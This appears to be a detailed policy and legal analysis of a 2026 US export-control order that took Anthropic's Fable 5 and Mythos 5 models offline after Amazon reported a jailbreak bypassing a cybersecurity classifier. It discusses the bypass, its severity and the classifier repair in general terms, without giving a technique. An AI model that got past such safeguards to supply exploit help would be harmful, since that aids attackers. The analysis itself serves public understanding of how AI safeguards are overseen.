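The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. According to the US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back that night and pointed out that the letter effectively meant taking them offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The 1 p.m. demand had also been for a complete withdrawal. If the official's account is right, the restriction on foreigners was a legal route to a general recall, and a quick way to check nationality would not have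 satisfied the government.

Another official told Mitchell that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This had little to do with the jailbreak, and although Anthropic could repair a classifier, it could not do much about the security of the government's networks. In the first days, it was therefore unclear what the company had to do to get its product back.

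### The rival accounts

Officials mostly gave their account anonymously, though David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave his in public posts. Much of Anthropic's account also comes from unnamed people close to the company.

| Question | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government agreed to the launch? | They tried to have it paused | The company had explicit approval |
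| What did the government ask for on 12 June? | A fix or a withdrawal | A withdrawal within 90 minutes |
| Did Anthropic refuse? | Yes, and it dismissed the problem | It never refused to fix anything |
| How dangerous was the bypass? | It could help make a cyber weapon work | It was narrow, and other models could do the same |
| Why restrict only Anthropic? | No other model had reached the level of Mythos | The same standard would halt every frontier release |

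Mitchell's official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the models, which could mean before 9 June, but the detailed accounts describe only the efforts of 12 June, when the public already had Fable 5. It is also uncertain whether the government approved the launch, as Anthropic claims. One source close to the company said the government had approved it, another said only that the government had not objected, and neither side has published a document.

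Officials also had no finished procedure for approving or refusing the launch, because Executive Order 14409 was a week old. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*). Anthropic may have thought the test ended when the government let the launch go ahead, while officials expected the company to keep following their lead afterwards. Such misunderstandings are likely when a review has no written rules.

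The two sides' accounts of the refusal can both be partly true. Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the models within 90 minutes, but it could refuse to do that and still be willing to fix a weakness. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company first answered that the bypass was "not a real issue". This is believable, since that night Anthropic publicly called the affair a misunderstanding. Its complaint about missing details is also somewhat weaker because Amazon had already told the company about the finding.

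Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Such use would justify acting very quickly, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### How serious the finding was

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It wrote on 30 June that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, also produced the same demonstration of an exploit, so an attacker could get this particular help without Fable 5.

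The comparison is good evidence of what Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence of what someone else might have obtained with the same bypass, because researchers may demonstrate a bypass on an easy example when it would also work on harder ones. Fox Business reported that the bypass gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos. A direct test would be to try the bypass on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can exploit and count the successes, but neither side has published one. Anthropic's first description, on 12 June, mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It did not acknowledge the exploit code until 30 June.

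Most outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the model had given the kind of help defenders normally want from AI, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders sent an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) put the number above a hundred, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without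 any real risk to justify it. Some of them had an interest in the outcome, since Google was a Glasswing partner and had also lost access to Mythos 5.

The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claims. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the signatories as calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Epoch AI's benchmarks had also shown that the earlier Mythos Preview had a real lead in exploitation. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, officials had good reason to worry about any hole in the filter between the model and the public, even if this one was small.

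A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, but Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both judgments can be right, because strong safeguards may still have one weakness that an agency wants fixed. On the public evidence, the finding justified a quick repair but was too weak to justify a recall.

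### The case for retaliation

Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them something to cite when he celebrated the export controls in a post and wrote that each day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked" the company out (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

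Other officials sounded personally aggrieved. "They screwed us," one told Axios. The administration resented Anthropic's choice of outside expert, whom it viewed as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude at the company. None of these complaints concerned what the model could do. The R Street Institute pointed out that the government had imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

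Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support his denial. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic, and Bessent, who argued for pulling the model, had helped bring the company back into discussions. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested at least 13 billion dollars in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company suffered. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, when officials were already uneasy about Mythos partners such as SK Telecom. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no similar dispute, to limit GPT-5.6.

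Officials said GPT-5.5 was treated differently because no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. That explanation makes sense if the danger was everything Mythos 5 could do once someone got past the filter, but little sense if it was what Amazon had extracted, since GPT-5.5 could provide that too.

The evidence for deliberate punishment is therefore thin. Distrust much more likely led officials to choose a harsher measure than they would have used against a company they liked. They more or less said so when they blamed Anthropic's tone. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) also faulted how the company dealt with the government. Anthropic may well have handled the calls badly, but that is a poor reason for hospitals and software firms to lose a product.

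### Narrower options

The order went further than either of its stated reasons required. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's filter, but it gave the selected partners using Mythos 5 nothing new, because they already had that model without cybersecurity safeguards. Officials could therefore have left Mythos 5 running for the American partners whose access they had no reason to question.

The government did roughly this two weeks later. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on an approved list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it, as could Anthropic's own. Officials could have drawn up at least a short list on 12 June, because Anthropic had consulted US security agencies months earlier when it gave Mythos Preview to about 40 American software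 companies. It would have been even easier to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff.

A second option was to limit the ban to the countries that worried the government. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog observes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. A ban on those countries would have matched the stated danger and spared Britain and South Korea, but it would have achieved little, since Anthropic already prohibited use from China and a capable spy can pose as somebody else. The broader ban had a similar weakness because, as the R Street Institute notes, nothing in it stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

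The most promising option for Fable 5 was to repair it while it stayed online. It already had a filter that sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have widened that filter overnight to catch far more programming work, then narrowed it once engineers had trained a better classifier. Programmers would have had worse service for two weeks, but everyone else could have kept using the model. However, officials would have had to trust a filter that had just failed, and the 90-minute deadline left no time to test a new one. A deadline of two or three days would have given Anthropic time to test a repair, and officials could still have required a shutdown if it failed. The main argument against a longer deadline is the suspicion that someone in China was already using the bypass.

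Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from several agencies had joined the calls on 12 June, so Commerce did not act alone. But a formal review might have made them write down the danger and compare the remedies before Lutnick sent the letter.

### The talks and the terms of return

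Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan reported. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers* that on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain itself and to say whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

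The talks went better when they became more technical. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction. In the 26 June letter, addressed to Brown, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and kept Fable 5 under the ban. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online the next day.

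*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's final letter was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). The law firm notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

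In its announcement, Anthropic said the repair was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When an attempt does get through, the company says, the answer may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

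The benefit may also be small. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Someone who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get much the same help. The repair is valuable mainly if the technique would also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and the two sides disagreed about whether it would.

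Anthropic's promises about future releases go further than the repair:

- Before broad release, it will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test the safeguards as well as the model, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside them.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and hand over its threat reports before publication.
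- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Executive Order 14409 had asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Anthropic has now promised that access, and the government can bring back the controls if the company breaks its promise. Anthropic did not define how large an advance must be for a model to qualify, so the two sides could still disagree about which models the promise covers.

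The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. An official who disagreed would have to name a task that Fable 5 could do with the bypass and GPT-5.5 could not. The scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides used the word "jailbreak" for dangers of very different severity. It would not settle who does the scoring, and a developer has an incentive to score its own product low. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised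 to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. These steps address the officials' complaint that the company had been slow to take the problem seriously.

### What each side gained, and what customers lost

The government got early access to future models and the continuing power to switch them off. In July Kessler told Congress that the controls had been a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). In September Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

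The episode may make developers less willing to cooperate with the government. A cyber lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for testing if it believed that officials would act drastically on inaccurate results. Abroad, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the episode drove European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models offer them a cheaper alternative.

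Anthropic recovered its best products and a working relationship with the administration. It needed both because it had filed confidentially to go public, with a latest valuation of $965 billion. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility from the government could have hindered the offering. The risk of another shutdown, which the settlement did not remove, could have hindered it too.

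Anthropic's direct losses may have been smaller than they looked. The models were expensive to run, and Anthropic had planned to include them in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Subscribers got about three days before the shutdown. From 1 to 7 July they could use Fable 5 again for up to half of their weekly limits, which brought their total to around ten of the planned fourteen days. After that they had to buy credits.

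Businesses lost a tool that some were already using. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The loss was more urgent for security teams, because companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find flaws and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the halt shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. None of these accounts includes an estimate of the damage.

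Customers had no part in the settlement. The Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated it out of public view, as senators complained in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Ordinary contracts also gave customers little help. Spencer Fane explains that a typical service agreement gives credits for a short outage and lets the customer terminate after a very long one, and that the 18-day outage fell between the two. It advises companies to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to require the supplier to pass on any warning from BIS and help customers move to another model. Anthropic itself had only a few hours' warning on 12 June, so a customer with such a clause would still have needed a second model ready to use.

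## Whether export law reaches use of a model online

The order of 12 June 2026 rested on a reading of export law that the government had never used before. Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on servers it controlled, but the Commerce Department treated foreign customers' sending prompts and receiving answers as an export of the models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of laws on transfers of sensitive technology to target "the mere usage" of AI. No court has ruled on this reading, which is hard to defend when applied to ordinary users but much easier to defend when applied to employees who handle a model's weights.

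### The letter and its two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes US controls on civilian goods with military uses. BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most specific controls appear on a public list, where exporters can look up an item, such as a type of chip, and see which countries they need a licence to ship it to.

BIS can bypass the list by sending one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. Commerce does not publish the letters, and public restrictions often follow. The letters suit urgent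 cases, such as a shipment about to leave for a weapons laboratory.

According to the text News Times carried, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists what counted as an export: sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. The last of these is a "deemed export", which the law treats as a shipment to the person's own country.

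Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is a BIS rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Anthropic had little chance of getting a licence, because under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also describe everything it knows about the item's military-intelligence use, and Anthropic would have had no such use to describe for a customer who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

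Three hypothetical Canadians, all covered by the order, illustrate the legal problems. The first is a programmer in Toronto who subscribes to Fable 5. The second works for a software company in Seattle on a temporary visa and uses Fable 5 through her employer's account. The third is an Anthropic engineer, also on a visa, who works directly with the weights.

### Is a model "technology"?

The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. The information can take any form, and the examples include blueprints, diagrams, formulae and "models". *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the text.

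The word "models" does not help Commerce. It dates back to at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and it appears alongside diagrams and formulae, where it plainly means engineering models.

Model weights fit the category of controlled technology better, because they are information and nobody can run the model without them. BIS treated some model weights as controlled technology in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put them on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS has not enforced it. Commerce therefore had no list entry that was being enforced to apply to Fable 5 a year later, which helps explain why it used a letter.

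Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and did not mention the weights. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The letter also didn't identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce could reply that the model is software and that the weights are necessary to use it. Although this argument is rather circular, it may be enough to cover the engineer who handles the weights. It doesn't cover the programmer in Toronto, who never receives them.

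### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

BIS's *Export* defines an export as either an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Under BIS's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when somebody passes it on in speech or writing.

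When the Toronto programmer uses Fable 5, only an answer crosses the border. Her counterpart in Seattle sees an answer that reveals neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

BIS had also answered companies' questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions:

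- In BIS (2009), a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
- In 2011 BIS considered foreign staff who maintain a provider's servers. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises the answer: the work does not amount to a deemed export of the customers' data to those staff, but giving them other controlled technology could still need a licence.
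- In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS dealt with foreigners who use an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS concluded that no export of software takes place.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's case. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* illustrates it with a foreigner who runs Photoshop on a server in the United States and can do everything a local copy would allow. The export lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how providers of such services could serve foreigners without export authorisation. Mayer Brown reports that the industry has relied widely on all three opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. BIS told a provider in 2009 that it need not ask about nationality, but in 2026 it expected Anthropic to sort its users by nationality in an evening.

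The opinions are not binding precedents, though, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The 2009 customers supplied their own data and programs, and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas Anthropic's model writes the answer itself and the company monitors the traffic. In 2014 BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though no software left the country. A licence could therefore be required if a particular answer contains controlled technology.

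The Harvard essay also argues from the rules for ordinary software. Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the version a computer runs. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the essay argues, the possibility of copying a model through its answers shouldn't make giving someone access to the model a release.

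This argument works well for the Seattle employee but less well for the programmer in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. Anyone who emails object code to Toronto has still transmitted software out of the country, so the Toronto programmer has to rely on the advisory opinions.

Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would extend the 2018 Act to cover a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that Congress did not think BIS already had this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law.

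### Can a rule about listed countries cover every foreigner?

The military-intelligence rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS can require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to those countries' military intelligence services. The rule applies to their agents wherever they are, including a Russian military intelligence officer who opens an account in Toronto.

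This gives Commerce its basis for including Canada. An online account can hide the person behind it, so any foreign account might belong to a Russian or Chinese officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about diversion, but it knows of no precedent for responding to that worry with a licence requirement for every foreign person.

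The words "specific exports" are the main obstacle. If they cover every use of a model by every foreigner, it is hard to think of anything they exclude.

Commerce would have an even harder case to make about the Canadian in Seattle. The EAR treat a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which for her is Canada. That would be true even if she had been born in China and later become a Canadian citizen. Commerce would have to argue that an export to Canada that took place in Seattle carried an unacceptable risk of reaching a military intelligence service somewhere else. It might have evidence of that risk for one employee, but it can't have had evidence for all of them.

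The other legal ground, section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, does not list countries. Officials must consider which countries already face restrictions and who might use the technology, but they may set the level of control. If Commerce can use this provision, it has a better basis for a worldwide rule.

### Was review or public notice required?

Section 4817 allows interim controls, including an individual notice of the kind Lutnick sent, but only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the president sets up a process involving Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify the technology. The officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a period for public notice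 and comment.

None of the published accounts of the order mentions such a process for frontier models. Commerce could argue that an interim control is pointless if officials must first spend months collecting comments. That argument has some force, since the statute lists informing one person as an example of an interim control. But "interim" can just as easily mean the time between identifying a technology and publishing full regulations. That reading fits the sentence better, because the interim controls apply to technology that officials have already identified.

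The military-intelligence rule does not require a public process; BIS need only inform the company. Commerce could therefore act immediately under that rule, which concerns a few countries, or impose a worldwide control under the statute, which requires a public process first. On 12 June it wanted to impose a worldwide control immediately, and it is not clear that citing both provisions together allows that.

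### Does the exception for published material apply?

Software and technology fall outside the EAR once they have been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists examples, including libraries, open websites and subscriptions that anyone can buy. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because it had sold Fable 5 widely.

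The argument that Anthropic published the models is probably weak. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but subscribers received answers and had no copy of the model to pass on. Mythos 5 was never open to the public. Claiming publication would also undercut Anthropic's best point, which is that customers never receive the model.

The exception does cover open weights that a developer posts for anyone to download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes the irony that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions. On Commerce's reading, a Canadian needs a licence to query a model that stays on an American server, but can download an American open-weight model without one.

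### How the rules apply to each person

| Person | What the person receives | Is it an export of the model? | Commerce's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer in Toronto | Answers sent to Canada | Probably not | Some answers contain controlled technology |
| Visa holder in Seattle | Answers on a screen in the United States | Probably not | Some answers contain controlled technology or source code |
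| Visa holder who handles the weights | The weights themselves | Probably yes | The weights are the technology |

A green card would take both visa holders outside the deemed-export rule, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms.

Commerce's strongest case concerns the engineer. The Harvard essay agrees that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The engineer could still argue that her access is only potential if she has permission to open the files but never does. She could also argue that the exclusion for object code should cover weights, since a computer runs them and no human can read them. BIS's 2025 decision to class weights as technology counts against this second argument. Even if both arguments fail, Commerce still has to connect the engineer, who is Canadian, to one of the listed countries, or show that it identified the technology properly under section 4817.

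The deemed-export theory also creates problems for the Seattle employer. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might make a deemed export if their internal tools passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Some tools switch automatically to the newest model available, so a company could start making deemed exports without changing anything or knowing it. The firm advised clients to trace every connection to such models and identify their foreign staff.

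### The best case for the order

A government lawyer defending the order should start with the models' answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some answers could themselves be controlled technology. Suppose Fable 5 explained to the Toronto programmer how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks. An American consultant who emailed her the same explanation would be exporting it, and there is no obvious reason for the law to treat the explanation differently because a model wrote it. This theory also avoids the argument over "release", because the answer certainly reaches the user.

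One objection comes from BIS's 2009 opinion, which said that a provider is not normally the exporter of data produced by a customer's use of its computers. But the customer in that opinion supplied the program and the data, so the result was mostly the customer's own work. A customer who types one sentence and receives a working exploit has obtained the know-how from Anthropic's model.

The lawyer would then have to explain why a concern about some answers justified a ban on all of them. According to Rozenshtein, Commerce would need to defend the ban as a precaution, because Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. If nobody can tell in advance which answers will get through, the only certain way to stop them is to require a licence for any access. The order's legality would then depend on how good the filters were, which Anthropic and the officials disagreed about.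 Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models produced the same results makes this case hard for Commerce to win.

Distillation, or training a copy on a model's answers, offers another argument for applying export law to online use. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted its models' abilities this way. Bulk access could thus give customers much of the value of the weights without the weights themselves. This is quite a strong policy argument but a less convincing reading of the EAR, because a single answer hands over almost nothing and BIS does not count potential access as a release. It would support a limit on customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, but hardly a ban on the employee in Seattle who asks for help with a memo.

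The government might also dismiss Anthropic's point that other models could do the same. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. He thinks the second approach has more merit than its critics admit, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Exporters of ordinary controlled goods also need a licence even if a competitor abroad sells something similar. Section 4817, however, requires officials to consider foreign development and whether a control would work, so under that provision at least, they have to ask what the restriction would achieve when attackers have alternatives.

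Lutnick made none of these arguments, which is their main weakness. His letter required a licence for two named models and did not mention dangerous answers, distillation or any controlled item that the models might help to build. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so a better theory devised later may not save the order.

### Why sanctions law fits no better

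The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its powers look in some ways better suited than export law to covering online use of a model, because the act covers many kinds of dealings with foreigners besides exports, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services.

But the Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act to block "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model's answers might well qualify. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Another possible basis is a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American information technology, but it was designed for imports and requires officials to identify particular adversaries, and Canada would be a strange country to name as one.

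Commerce also cannot simply borrow OFAC's approach to cloud services, because the two agencies act under different statutes. A broad meaning of "transaction" under OFAC's statutes does not change the meaning of "release" under Commerce's.

Section 4817(b)(4) forbids Commerce to use the provision Lutnick cited against technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the Berman Amendment. The Harvard essay describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, which is not quite true of this provision. The amendment has exceptions, including for some items that export law already controls, so it might not have protected Anthropic. But Commerce would have had to address an objection based on the amendment even under its own statute. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

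### Questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process. They cited the wrong subsection for that process, but the question was a good one. They wanted answers by 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day to restore some access to Mythos 5, but Commerce does not appear to have answered the members in public.

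At his House hearing in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of interagency review by saying that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications need, S&P Global reported. He was right about the military-intelligence rule. But his answer did not address section 4817, under which the interagency process is used to identify the technology, not to approve particular licences.

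Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said this work was the responsibility of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He did not describe what CAISI had found about diversion to foreign military intelligence, the danger Lutnick named in his letter.

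Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward for the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the order's pathway, and that the industry now knows this. His answer is the best evidence so far for critics who call the review de facto licensing, because the official in charge of export controls named those controls as the consequence of not taking part. If BIS used them against a developer for declining a voluntary review, it would also have to explain how declining creates a risk of diversion to Russia or China.

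### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's product depended on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Those developers were in almost the same position as the Toronto programmer.

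Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company could not recover what it lost while competitors carried on. It asked the court to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. It also planned to ask the court to pause the order while it decided the case.

Anthropic did not join the case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

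A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the controls. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the judge never ruled on.

### Why short orders escape a ruling

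The government normally has 60 days to answer a lawsuit in federal court. The shutdown lasted 18 days, and Legion sued on the eleventh day. A judge can act faster on a request for a temporary halt, but still needs to hear from both sides, and might hesitate to overrule a national security decision after a few days of argument.

Once the government withdraws an order, the court usually has nothing left to strike down. American courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a ruling. Legion might have qualified, because it still employed Canadians and depended on Anthropic, and Lutnick had kept the right to bring the controls back. But it would have had to show that it was reasonably likely to face such controls again, and with its models back, it had little reason to keep paying lawyers to try.

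The 2018 Act makes a challenge harder still by exempting Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A plaintiff therefore has to show a more serious fault than carelessness or poor explanation, for example that Commerce had no power to issue the order or that the order violated the Constitution.

Anthropic had the most to complain about, but it was negotiating with the officials it would have had to sue. A settlement in June was worth far more to it than a court victory the following year. The same will probably be true of the next developer. A court is more likely to rule if an order lasts for months, or if a company fights a penalty for disobeying one.

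Until then, Commerce can keep using its reading. Lutnick's partial relief on 26 June covered exports and deemed exports to approved organisations and "their foreign national employees", as Reddie quotes it. On 30 June he said that a licence was "no longer required" for any of these, after BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Both times he gave foreigners permission to use the models, and he never conceded that they could have used them without it.

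### Later rules and the pending bill

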